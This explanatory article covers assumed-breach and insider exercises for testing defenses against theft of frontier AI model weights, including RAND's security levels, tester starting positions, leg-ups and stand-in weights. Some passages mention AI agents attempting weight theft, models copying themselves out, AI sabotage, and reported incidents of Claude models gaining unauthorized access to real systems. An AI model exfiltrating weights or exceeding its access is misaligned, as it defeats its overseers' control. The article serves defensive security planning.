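# Assumed-breach and insider exercises as tests of defenses against AI model weight theft

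## What these exercises are and what they are meant to protect

An assumed-breach exercise is a security test in which an organization gives the tester access inside its network at the start, instead of having them break in. In an insider scenario, which is one form of this exercise, the tester acts as an employee or contractor, with that person's access and knowledge. Both examine what an intruder could do once inside. At a company that develops frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time), one of the most damaging things an intruder could do is steal a copy of a model's weights.

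### Model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Producing them costs far more than using them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organization RAND that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The report estimates that running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

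Whoever holds the file can also escape the developer's safeguards. Sella Nevo, first author of the RAND report, explained why in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A developer monitors traffic to its own servers, so it can't see how a thief uses a copy running elsewhere. The copy keeps the guardrails trained into the model, but the thief can remove them with further training.

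The developer also can't cancel a stolen copy of the model as it could a stolen password, because the file is on someone else's disk and the thief can pass on more copies. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. In Rodriguez and Harris, Rodriguez asked whether the loss matters much when a better model will soon replace the stolen one, and Nevo answered that it depends on the thief's purpose. In a race between countries, a stolen model loses value over time, though the theft might still save years of work. If the worry is that someone will use the model to do serious harm, a newer model elsewhere doesn't reduce that danger.

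The large size of model weights makes them harder to steal, because moving that much data takes time and shows up in network traffic. Based on an outside estimate for GPT-4, RAND assumed that frontier models take up terabytes of storage, and it expected them to grow. One setup in its report limits the server holding the weights to sending out 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, transferring a one-terabyte file would take about 285 years.

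The real margin is smaller because a thief could store each weight in only 4 bits and still have a model that performs well. For some designs, a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises defenders to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, which reduces the 285 years to 29. Size also protects only the weights. The model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, is small enough for an engineer to remember.

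### The stages of a theft

A theft of weights from inside a company's systems has four stages, and the thief has to avoid notice throughout. The first is entry, for instance by tricking an employee into giving up a login. The second is lateral movement, which means moving through the network from that first account or machine towards the weight enclave (the systems that store or run the weights). The third is access to the weights themselves, which may be encrypted on a server or held behind a program that blocks their release. The fourth is exfiltration, which means getting the weights out of the company's systems.

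The SolarWinds espionage campaign, which began in 2019 and did not concern AI models, shows how much of an attack can happen after the attackers get in. As Nevo recounts in Rodriguez and Harris, the attackers hid a backdoor in a routine software update that 18,000 organizations installed, then chose more than 200 of these organizations for closer attention. The backdoor stayed inactive for about two weeks before contacting its operators, who manually directed it to spread to other machines and steal emails and documents. Later estimates suggest that the attackers had about 14 months of undetected access. Once the update was installed, better defenses at the point of entry would not have shortened that access.

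Three kinds of control matter most for the exercises, and each acts mainly on a different stage.

Segmentation means dividing networks, accounts and permissions so that access to one part does not give access to another. It restricts an intruder's movement, so someone who controls an engineer's laptop should have no route from there to the weight enclave.

Multi-party authorization acts on the access stage by requiring anyone who wants access to weights to get another person's approval. RAND recommends that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code, and that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights.

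Egress limits cap or filter the data that may leave the weight enclave, which makes it harder to remove the weights. For its stricter levels of protection, RAND recommends enforcing the cap in hardware, for example with cables of limited bandwidth, and suggests limiting the data that leaves each year to around 5 percent of the size of the weights.

Some thefts bypass this chain. A forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected server lets a thief avoid the enclave and all its controls. RAND also lists attacks in which an outsider reconstructs or imitates a model by sending many queries through its public interface. An exercise that starts inside the network can find the forgotten copy, but it usually reveals nothing about the query attacks.

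### What each kind of exercise covers

A penetration test looks for exploitable weaknesses in a particular system, which may sit at any point on the chain. In The CyberWire's *The BlueHat Podcast 7.24.24* (2024), Craig Nelson of Microsoft compared a cloud provider to a bank, where penetration testers help the engineers check the vault while they design it. Red teaming, in his account, deals with the "gray space" where separate technologies connect, because real attackers do not respect the boundaries between them. But people use the terms loosely. Microsoft's *Understand application penetration testing* describes its red team's work as continuous penetration testing, so a test's label does not reliably indicate what the testers did.

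In a full red-team exercise, a team playing the attacker receives a goal and finds its own way to it from outside. This is the most realistic format, but the team can test each control only after beating the ones before it. If the company's outer defenses hold, the exercise ends at entry and does not show whether the egress limits work. An assumed-breach exercise avoids this problem by starting the team inside. It can show how far an intruder would get from a certain point, but not how likely an intruder is to reach that point.

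| Exercise | Entry | Movement | Access to weights | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | If in scope | If in scope | If in scope | If in scope |
| Full red-team exercise | Yes | Only after entry succeeds | Only after movement succeeds | Only after access succeeds |
| Assumed-breach exercise | No | Yes, from the point where the tester starts | Yes, if the tester gets there or starts there | Yes, if the tester gets there or starts there |
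| Insider scenario | No | In part, since an employee already has some access | Yes, including misuse of real permissions | Yes, if the tester obtains the weights |

As the table suggests, a tester who is granted entry can still be stopped at a later stage. One who starts on an office laptop and fails to leave the office network never reaches the enclave, so the choice of starting position matters a great deal.

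The insider scenario covers a different threat, a thief whose access is legitimate. In Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo gives the example of a company that lets 50 employees read the full weights and is 98 percent confident in each. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. The calculation assumes the employees are independent of one another, and the 98 percent is illustrative, not measured. Still, it shows why a company cannot rely on careful hiring alone. Requiring a second approver might reduce the risk, because on the same figures the chance that at least two of the 50 are willing to steal is about 26 percent, and those two would still have to find each other.

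### The origin of "assume breach"

The idea behind these exercises is older than the concern about weights. Microsoft dates its "Assume Breach" strategy to 2009. In December 2010, shortly after WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables, Debora Plunkett of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, told a conference that "we have to build our systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in", as Fox News reported. The trade publication eWeek called this old advice, and Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, wrote that good security had always assumed some breaches and layered its defenses to deal with them.

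Microsoft made the idea routine, then publicized it in November 2014 with a white paper on how it tests its cloud services. The announcement, Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014), describes a standing team that plays sophisticated adversaries so that the company can measure how well it detects and responds to them. In *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, Shinder (2016) applied the idea to budgets, arguing that a company that may already have undetected intruders might gain more by spending on detection and response around its most valuable assets than by spending more on keeping attackers out.

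In *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure*, published by the Australian trade publication iTnews, John Walton, who managed security for Microsoft's Office 365, described how the company runs these exercises. A red team attacks and a blue team defends. The blue team does not know whether an intrusion is an exercise, so it treats each one as real until it can trace it to the red team. The red team tries to reach the company's secrets and records how long that takes. If nobody has caught it after a set time, it deliberately sets off an alarm so that the blue team can practice responding. It takes out Microsoft's own internal data and fake data, never customers' data. Afterwards the teams compare lists of what the red team attacked and what the blue team noticed, and they first work to close the gap between the two. An AI developer can use fake data in the same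 way by creating stand-in weights, a harmless file of realistic size under the same protection as real weights, for the tester to try to take.

Microsoft's "Assume Breach", though, is a strategy for deciding where to put money and attention, and Walton's red team still began by finding a way in. An assumed-breach exercise starts with the attacker already inside. A company can follow the strategy for years without running such an exercise, so its claim to "assume breach" is no evidence of how well its inner controls work.

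### RAND's 2024 framework

RAND's report "Securing AI Model Weights" applied this approach to model weights and gave developers and governments common terms for it. The report lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that could help an attacker steal weights, in nine categories that range from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and military takeover. It sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection needed against the attacker class with the same number. The report recommends more demanding testing at higher levels.

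| Level | Attackers it should stop | Testing that enters at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Yearly review by the company's own security staff |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Review and penetration test by an accredited outside firm |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-funded outside red team with employee credentials and access to designs and code |
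| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Attempts to remove data that start at the server holding the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Active search for vulnerabilities that nobody has yet reported |

The entries for SL3 and SL4 amount to an insider scenario and an assumed-breach exercise. At SL3, the outside team may also ask for any further access it needs to test another part of the system. This is because RAND introduces a requirement at that level for two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. Testers must test each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system counts as having failed. To test an inner layer separately, they must first be let past the outer one. RAND requires four layers at SL4 and eight at SL5.

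The framework also starts to cover insiders at SL3. RAND leaves them out of the threat model for SL2, though it warns that they are among the biggest risks to a company at that level. Its SL3 insider program includes background checks for all staff, extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to weights or other sensitive systems, and training in how to report suspicious behavior. To support the training, RAND cites an American defense study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 percent of those cases, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest.

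The evidence for all this is expert judgment. The researchers interviewed 32 people according to the methods chapter (31 according to the conclusion), including 14 staff of frontier AI companies, six government security specialists and two experts on insider threats. The experts rated how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker on a scale from 1 to 5, and the published scores roughly mark the center of their opinions. The scores also assume a victim with only SL1 protection, except where a vector is aimed at a specific defense, so they are of little use for estimating an attacker's chances against a well-defended laboratory. The researchers then assigned each protective measure, broadly, to the lowest security level at which the matching class of attacker could carry out the attack it blocks.

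RAND (2024) said in its press release for the report that the levels are guidelines and not part of a compliance regime. No one certifies companies at SL3, although RAND published a fuller set of controls for that level in 2026. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about egress limits. According to RAND, some considered these limits extremely useful and only slightly inconvenient, while others considered them ineffective and a serious burden on legitimate work.

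## Choosing where the tester starts

The planner of an assumed-breach exercise has to choose which account, machine and knowledge the tester starts with. This starting position largely determines which controls the tester will meet. The choice depends on an earlier decision not to test how an attacker gets in, which saves time but leaves part of the risk untested.

### The argument over skipping entry

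One reason to start the tester inside is that a capable attacker will probably get in eventually. As a hypothetical example, if each attempt had a 2 percent chance of success and attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed would be 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that stops one fraudulent email will tend to stop the next. Still, a testing team that fails to get in for a month has learned little about what several years of attempts would achieve.

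An attacker also has many ways in. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the defenses for its model Claude Opus 4, lists six routes of attack that the company considered. Four are routes to initial compromise: employees' devices, suppliers, physical intrusion (including coercion of staff) and cloud-hosted systems. The other two are gaining further permissions and taking the data out. A team that starts outside might try one or two of the first four, which leaves less time for the last two. If entry takes nine weeks of a 12-week exercise, three weeks remain to test segmentation, multi-party authorization and egress limits.

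Some controls are meant to work after an attacker has gotten in. Anthropic expects its egress limits eventually to make theft very difficult even for an attacker who has otherwise significantly compromised its systems. It also argues that two-party control, its version of multi-party authorization, makes the compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights. Both claims assume a breach, so a tester who starts inside can check them directly.

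An exercise that starts the tester inside the company's systems does not measure how often attackers get in. A company whose tester gets from an engineer's laptop to the stand-in weights still does not know whether an attacker would gain control of such a laptop once a year or once a century, so it should not quote the result as its chance of losing the weights. It has to estimate how often entry succeeds from other sources, such as full red-team exercises, simulated phishing emails and records of past incidents. A large company will have plenty of records on stolen logins, but it may have none on intruders who arrive directly at a server running a model, and would then have to guess how often that happens.

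A tester who skips entry leaves none of the traces that a real intruder might leave on the way in. The defenders get no early warning, so the exercise may understate how quickly they would catch a thief. The control team, the few people in the company who know of the exercise and supervise it, can partly correct for this by creating some of those traces when the tester starts, such as a login from an unfamiliar device. An insider scenario doesn't need this correction, because an employee who logs in as usual leaves no signs of a break-in.

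If the tester starts with broad access, the people who run the system may dismiss the finding. When a tester who begins as an administrator takes the stand-in weights within a day, an engineer can fairly reply that no outsider would begin with that much access. The planners can answer this objection by matching each starting point to a person or program that already has that access. If 40 people hold a researcher role, a tester with a researcher's account simulates one of them losing a password or turning against the company.

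*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors hold each level of access, including access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. Companies could use the same counts to check the access they plan to give the tester. If a company finds that no person or program holds that access, the engineer's objection is right and the company should choose another starting point.

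The tester's starting point also affects how much a result means. A theft that starts from an ordinary laptop is alarming, while one that starts with an administrator's powers may only confirm what the engineers already knew. A failed attempt is more informative when the tester had an administrator's powers, because it is good evidence that whatever stopped the attempt works. A tester who fails from a laptop may never have reached the inner controls.

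### Seven starting positions

The table below compares seven starting points for the tester at a developer that keeps its weights in an enclave, requires a second person's approval before an employee can obtain them, and limits outgoing data. A service account is an account for software rather than a person, used for example to load weights onto servers. An inference server runs the finished model to answer users. A cluster administrator manages the large groups of machines that train or run the developer's models. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own; in the table, it has logins to the developer's internal systems.

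| Starting position | Controls it tests | Controls it bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employee laptop | Rules on what software may run; segmentation between the office network and the enclave; later controls only if the tester gets that far | Defenses against phishing, device theft and other ways in |
| Researcher account | Limits on what research permissions can reach; multi-party authorization, when the tester requests weights; egress limits, if the tester obtains them | Entry defenses; segmentation between office and research systems |
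| Contractor account | Separation between vendors' tools and internal systems; limits on which models and keys a contractor can reach | Entry defenses; controls on company laptops, if contractors use their own machines |
| Automated service account that reads weights | Rules on where the account may be used; alarms for unusual reading of weights; egress limits | Multi-party authorization; most segmentation |
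| Code running on an inference server | Protection of weights in the server's memory; isolation of that server from others; egress limits | Entry defenses; segmentation around the enclave; multi-party authorization |
| Cluster administrator | Whether one person can switch off logs, loosen egress limits or approve their own request | Entry defenses; most segmentation; many ordinary permissions |
| AI agent with internal credentials | Limits on the agent's permissions; monitoring of its actions; human review of its code | Entry defenses; background checks and other measures aimed at staff |

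The entries depend on how a company has built its systems. For example, if a developer lets ordinary staff log in to research machines, an exercise that starts from a staff laptop has little segmentation to test.

When a tester who starts on a laptop gets stuck early, planners can give the tester extra access (a "leg-up") to get past the defense that stopped them, or run a second exercise that starts further in.

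The service account matters because controls designed for people may not apply to it. Under the two-party control Anthropic described in May 2025, an employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A program that loads weights whenever a new server starts cannot practically wait for two people each time, so the company has to approve its access in advance. A tester who starts with a researcher's account may therefore find that multi-party authorization works as intended, but miss a way around it through the service account.

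An exercise that starts on the inference server, where the weights are already present and in use, is a good test of egress limits because little else stands between the tester and the outside, but it is a poor test of whether anyone could reach the server. This starting point is close to the one RAND recommends at SL4.

The contractor row reflects a real incident, though not one involving weight theft. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic received a tip in April 2026 about contractors at firms that label training data. A few of them had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a kind of password that lets a program use a service, and had used it to reach models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of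 it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

In that case, the separation between a vendor's tools and other models failed, but nobody breached the core network or took weights. An exercise that began with an employee's laptop would probably have missed the flaw, because it was on a platform that contractors used.

The AI agent is the newest of these starting points, and planners can test it in two ways. A human tester can take over the agent's credentials, which shows what its permissions allow. Or the company can direct a model to attempt the theft itself, which also shows whether the monitoring can handle the model's methods and speed. Delaney and colleagues recommend adversarial testing that gives the model the same access it has in actual use. They also point out that signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to guard against models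 that copy themselves out of the company.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after a misconfiguration let them reach the internet. Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for an evaluation, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often an agent would do this during ordinary work. But they do suggest that planners should not treat an agent as a passive holder of passwords.

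### Adding up the starts

A company that has tested several starts can combine the results with its estimates of how often an attacker would gain each one. If the starts are mutually exclusive, the chance of theft is the sum, over all starts, of the chance that the attacker gains a start multiplied by the chance of theft from it:

P(theft) = Σ P(start) × P(theft from that start)

Take three starts, with invented figures for one year.

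| Start | Chance that an attacker gains it | Chance of theft from it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employee laptop | 30% | 5% | 1.50% |
| Service account that reads weights | 2% | 60% | 1.20% |
| Cluster administrator | 0.5% | 90% | 0.45% |
| **Total** | | | **3.15%** |

The sum is 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.005 × 0.90 = 0.0315. An attacker is 15 times as likely to begin on a laptop as with the service account, yet the service account contributes almost as much to the total. A company that tested only from the laptop would examine less than half of the risk in this example. Its results would also probably be reassuring, since 95 percent of attempts from the laptop fail.

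"Mutually exclusive" means that at most one of these starts happens in the year, so the planner has to count each intrusion under the position where it began. If an attacker begins on a laptop and then captures the service account, that intrusion counts toward the laptop's 5 percent. The service account's 2 percent covers only attackers who begin there, perhaps because someone left its password in shared code. Counting the same intrusion in both rows would inflate the total. The assumption otherwise makes little difference because the figures are so small. If the three starts were independent and could happen in the same year, the chance of at least one theft would be 3.12 percent.

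The sum can also help a company compare improvements. Better segmentation that halves the chance of theft from a laptop lowers the total by 0.75 percentage points, to 2.40 percent. Tighter rules for the service account that halve its 60 percent lower the total by 0.60 points, to 2.55 percent. An egress limit that halves the chance of theft from every start lowers it by about 1.6 points, slightly more than stopping all laptop intrusions would. The egress limit has the largest effect because a thief has to get the weights out from any of the three starts. It doesn't help against an administrator who can switch it off, which is a reason to test that start too.

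The claim that capable attackers always get in seems incomplete, because the chance of theft depends on where they start. A company that assumes a breach still has to decide which starting point to plan for. The chance of theft is 5 percent if an attacker is certain to gain a laptop and begins nowhere else, but 60 percent if the attacker is certain to gain the service account.

None of these inputs is easy to measure. A single exercise gives one success or failure from each start, too little to distinguish a 60 percent chance of theft from a 40 percent chance. The frequency of the rare starts is even harder to measure. If an attacker gains the service account in 4 percent of years instead of 2 percent, the total rises to 4.35 percent and the service account becomes the largest item. The sum is therefore more useful for choosing which starts to test than for estimating a company's risk of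 theft precisely.

### Which insiders Anthropic set out to stop

A developer may also decide which starting points matter by stating which attackers it intends to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, a public set of commitments on managing catastrophic risks from its models, took effect on May 14, 2025. It describes an "ASL-3 Security Standard" for protecting weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. Its scope excludes states that specifically target the company, as well as about ten other groups with comparable resources.

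In a footnote, Anthropic divided employees into "basic" insiders, who have no permanent or temporary access to systems that process model weights, and "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access or can request temporary access. It promised robust controls against basic insiders and placed sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with any insider a state has compromised.

The labels "basic insider" and "sophisticated insider" are misleading because they describe a person's access, not their skill. A skilled hacker in the sales department counts as basic, while a careless researcher who is allowed to request an hour on the right machine counts as sophisticated. In terms of the seven starts, the policy covered an employee who misuses an ordinary laptop, but not a cluster administrator or a researcher with the right to request access. The policy's level is also easy to confuse with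 RAND's SL3, which has a similar number but does not exclude these insiders.

The exclusion was wider than before, when Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (Anthropic, 2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) reproduces the company's reasons in its changelog. The weapons risk behind the standard involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought this more likely to result from a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) than from theft. It also judged that the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk. The standard also addressed AI systems that automate research, but there the company worried mainly about sabotage by the systems themselves, which generally requires no theft.

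The argument from small numbers is the weakest of these, because a single theft by one employee could give many people an unguarded model, if they have the hardware to run it. The comparison with jailbreaks is more persuasive, at least while jailbreaks remain easier than theft.

The public dispute concerned people who work for other companies. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, yet it kept its weights in Amazon and Google data centers. He argued that a team at either company, with a senior executive's support, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights without much difficulty. He published the post the day Anthropic announced a partnership to host its models at Microsoft too.

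Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, including those run by cloud providers. Anthropic had said in May 2025 that its partners must have equivalent controls, including insider-threat protections and approval of access for model deployments. A second Anthropic employee instead told Habryka that the attack he described was outside the policy's scope, because people with authorized access at a partner company counted as insiders.

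Habryka thought this reading was unnatural, since everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that the broader reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, but he and others had expected 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to weights. He said he had taken "sophisticated" insiders to mean people with that authorization, and he did not know why the footnote refers instead to access to *systems* that process weights.

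The difference matters because a data-center technician may be able to touch a server without being authorized to read what is on it. The technician is a sophisticated insider, and therefore out of scope, if the definition covers anyone with access to systems. If it covers only people with authorized access to weights, the technician is not one, and a corporate espionage team that relies on the technician would seem to be back in scope. Habryka drew that conclusion and said it put Anthropic in violation again. The employee disputed parts of his account, and the two did not settle whether the company was meeting its commitment.

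They also disagreed about the danger itself, and their arguments addressed the two factors in the sum over starts. One was the chance that anyone would try. Habryka guessed there was about a 6 percent chance that Microsoft, Google or Amazon would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. The technology entrepreneur Max Hodak, in an exchange that Habryka reproduced, thought such a scheme close to impossible because it would be a felony and would permanently damage the company. The other factor was the chance that an attempt would work. Another commenter cited Amazon's Nitro System, which Amazon designed to give its staff no way to read customers' data, and an outside review that found no gaps undermining that claim. Habryka replied that there is a long history of successful attacks by people with unlimited access to the hardware.

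An exercise cannot measure an executive's willingness to commit a crime, but it could test the second factor. The tester would start from an eighth position, that of a technician who has physical access to a server holding stand-in weights but has no login to it. The cloud provider would have to consent and take part, since the developer does not own the machines.

Another commenter pointed out that outsiders often get in by hacking an insider and using that person's access, which affects the design of any exercise at a company with such a policy. If a criminal group takes over a researcher's account, the group is in scope, even though the researcher would be out of scope as a thief. Many technical controls will treat the two alike because the same account makes the same requests in both cases. A developer that leaves the researcher's account out of its exercises because sophisticated insiders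 are excluded would therefore also fail to test an attack that it has promised to resist.

Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, now mentions the division between basic and sophisticated insiders only in its changelog. For future models, Anthropic now prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about the risk rather than list specific controls. For the weapons risk that prompted the ASL-3 standard, it commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections. The policy does not redefine "insider", so the question about cloud providers' staff remains open. It does count AI systems as insiders in a plan to log all critical AI development work and search the logs for worrying behavior by people or models.

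Anthropic's strictest language on insiders applies to AI that could replace or dramatically accelerate the company's researchers. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such AI be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The controls would have to apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic makes this recommendation for the whole industry and states that it cannot commit to following it alone. The recommendation also deals largely with insiders who misuse or modify a model inside the company, which they can do without removing the weights.

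The old exclusion remained in place for a time after the May 2025 policy. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, as stating that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope for ASL-3" because stopping them would take security investments beyond what the company had achieved. This reason is franker than the one in the changelog because it concerns what the company could do, not only what the risk required. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a second such report, covering February to July 2026, so the February statement may not reflect Anthropic's current position.

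## Planning the exercise so that every control is reached

A tester who gets stuck at one control never reaches the next, so an exercise can leave some controls around the weights untested even when its starting position is well chosen.

### The coverage problem

Suppose a tester who starts on an employee's laptop gets through segmentation in 30 percent of runs. In 30 percent of those, the tester also gets past multi-party authorization and can read the weights. The tester then reaches the egress limits in only 9 percent of runs (0.30 × 0.30). These figures are invented, but in any chain of fairly good controls, testers seldom reach the later ones.

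Low coverage can hide a useless control. If the egress limits in this example stop nothing, the tester still fails to take the weights in 91 percent of runs. A company that ran ten such exercises would have about a 39 percent chance (0.91^10) of seeing the tester fail every time, and might conclude that its egress limits work. To have a 90 percent chance of testing them at least once, it would need 25 exercises, which would take almost six years at 12 weeks each.

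Better outer defenses mean the inner controls are tested less often. If the company improves its segmentation so that the tester gets through in 10 percent of runs, the tester reaches the egress limits in only 3 percent. The company is safer, but it knows less about the egress limits, which it would depend on if segmentation failed. RAND's SL3 rule that testers must check each layer separately would prevent this.

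### Ways to reach the inner controls

One remedy is to run several short exercises, each starting just inside a different boundary, so that every control is tested. One tester might start on a laptop, another on a machine in the weight enclave without permission to read the weights, and another in control of a program that can already read them. The planner can multiply the success rates to estimate the chance of theft, but this ignores anything a thief gains at one stage that helps at the next. If testers get past segmentation, authorization and the egress limits in 30, 30 and 50 percent of separate runs, the product is 4.5 percent. But if the way past segmentation is to take over an administrator's account that can also approve requests for weights, everyone who passes segmentation also passes authorization, and the chance of theft is 15 percent.

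Leg-ups let the tester reach later controls within a single continuous exercise. The tester attacks each control in turn, and if one still holds on an agreed date, the control team gives the tester enough access to try the next. The tester keeps the passwords and knowledge gathered so far, and the alarms the tester set off stay in the logs. However, the defenders get no chance to detect the step that a leg-up skips. A tester who needed help may also be less capable than a thief who could have gotten that far alone. Stopping a tester who had two leg-ups is therefore weaker evidence that the egress limits work than stopping one who had none.

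Direct tests of single controls cost the least and are the least realistic. An engineer might try to send a set amount of data out of the enclave to check whether the cap stops it, then repeat the test 50 times with small changes to get a usable failure rate. But the people who run the control usually know about the test, and the engineer tries only what the planner has thought of. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets testing standards for financial firms, similarly states that conventional penetration tests do not assess a full attack on a firm's people, processes and technology.

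Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, suggest another arrangement for exercises in which testers try to tamper with a model. The testers begin with full access, knowledge of the defenses and plenty of time, and gradually lose these advantages in later rounds. In a theft exercise, testers would start next to the weights, so they would test the innermost control from the outset. Later rounds would show how much access a thief needs to succeed despite the defenders' efforts.

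A company with a limited budget could test each control directly and then run a single exercise with leg-ups. The direct tests would find simple faults, such as a cap that someone forgot to switch on, before the company pays for 12 weeks of a skilled team's time.

### How European financial rules handle leg-ups

European financial regulators have written detailed rules for the same problem. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a European Union law, requires certain financial firms to undergo "threat-led penetration testing" at least every three years, the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow reports. The Commission's standards for these tests follow TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank (ECB)'s framework for realistic attacks on financial firms. The tests run on live systems and cover a whole attack from the outside, instead of assuming a breach. Their planning rules carry over to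 assumed-breach exercises on model weight theft, although the tests themselves don't involve model weights.

The European Commission defines a leg-up as "assistance or information provided by the control team to the testers" so that they can continue along an attack path when they cannot advance on their own and have no other reasonable alternative. The definition includes cases where the testers lack time or resources. ECB (2025) adds that testers may also be stuck because the firm has successfully protected itself. A leg-up can therefore be a sign that a control works, and a company shouldn't treat it as an embarrassment.

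The testers and the control team agree on leg-ups before the test begins. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), the test plan states what each leg-up is, who grants it and by when. The plan also divides the time into "in, through and out" phases, which cover entering the firm's systems, moving through them to the target, and getting out again. Active testing lasts at least 12 weeks to give the testers time for all three phases. An assumed-breach exercise skips the "in" phase, and its planner could divide the same 12 weeks as follows.

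| Weeks | Control under test | Leg-up if the control still holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Segmentation | An account on a machine in the enclave, without permission to read weights |
| 5–8 | Multi-party authorization | Control of a program that already has approved access to the stand-in weights |
| 9–12 | Egress limits | None, since the exercise ends here |

With this schedule, the tester spends at least four weeks on the egress limits in every run, instead of reaching them in 9 percent of runs.

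The ECB advises against leg-ups that give testers direct access to a flag (an objective that the testers must reach) or disable security controls. The leg-up in week 8 is therefore a program with approved access. If the control team switched off multi-party authorization instead, the tester would face a system that no real thief would encounter. If the developer's objective counts reading the stand-in weights as a flag, the week 8 leg-up gives testers direct access to that flag. The developer can avoid this conflict by defining the only flag as a copy of those weights outside the company and treating read access as a milestone.

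The ECB also says that any background information a firm gives its testers at the start should be information that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and no legal or ethical limits. A network diagram that a thief could piece together over six months would qualify.

In tests overseen by European regulators, the control team and a test manager from the regulator must both approve each leg-up. An AI developer that runs its own exercise has no such official, so its control team could delay a leg-up until too little time remains to test a control it suspects is weak. Fixed dates in the plan make this harder, and an outside party could hold a copy.

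DNB, the Dutch central bank, has a testing framework that is lighter than TIBER and closer to what a developer needs. Advanced Red Teaming (ART) lets testers start from an assumed compromise, whereas TIBER requires the whole attack (DNB, 2024). ART still requires live systems and a control team, but one scenario is enough. DNB's *Advanced Red Teaming (ART)* describes the tests as voluntary, with no pass or fail. In the 2026 version, DNB still lets institutions choose the modules that suit them. That flexibility is useful for learning, but it means that a statement such as "we completed an ART test" would not show which controls the testers reached.

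### Objective and stand-in weights

The plan starts with the objective, which should be to get the stand-in weights out of the company's systems. General administrator access is a less suitable objective, although gaining it would reveal a serious weakness. An administrator may still be unable to push a large file through a hardware cap, and a thief who controls the right service account may not need administrator access.

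The objective also has to state how much of the stand-in file testers must extract for the theft to count as successful. A thief could compress real weights, but testers can't compress a file of random data, so requiring a complete copy would understate the risk. RAND advises treating weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, which suggests counting the extraction of 10 percent of the file as a successful theft.

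Nobody should move the real weights in an exercise. Doing so would put the extra copy that the controls are meant to prevent on a tester's equipment, which is probably less secure than the enclave. The European Commission lists the disclosure of data among the inherent risks of testing live systems. The ECB therefore wants testers to explain beforehand where their equipment is and how they will secure the data they take out, and to delete sensitive material afterwards. These precautions may be enough for a bank's data, but a leak of weights is irreversible, so a developer's plan should forbid testers from copying real weights and require them to call the control team if they find they could.

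The stand-in has to be stored in the real enclave, with the same encryption, permissions, approval process and alarms as the real weights. If it is stored on a less protected server, a successful theft shows little about how secure the real weights are.

A stand-in also distorts the result if access to it is easier to detect than access to the real weights. If servers read the real weights 2,000 times a day, one extra read by a thief would be easy to miss. But if no program normally reads the stand-in, the tester's single read is the only entry in the file's log, and an alarm for unusual access will probably catch it. The company would then credit its monitoring with a success that it might not repeat with the real weights. To avoid this, programs should read the stand-in about as often as the real file. The company could use an open-weight model as the stand-in. Servers could load it and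 answer questions with it, and its loss would do no harm because its weights are already public. It might need padding to match the size of a frontier model.

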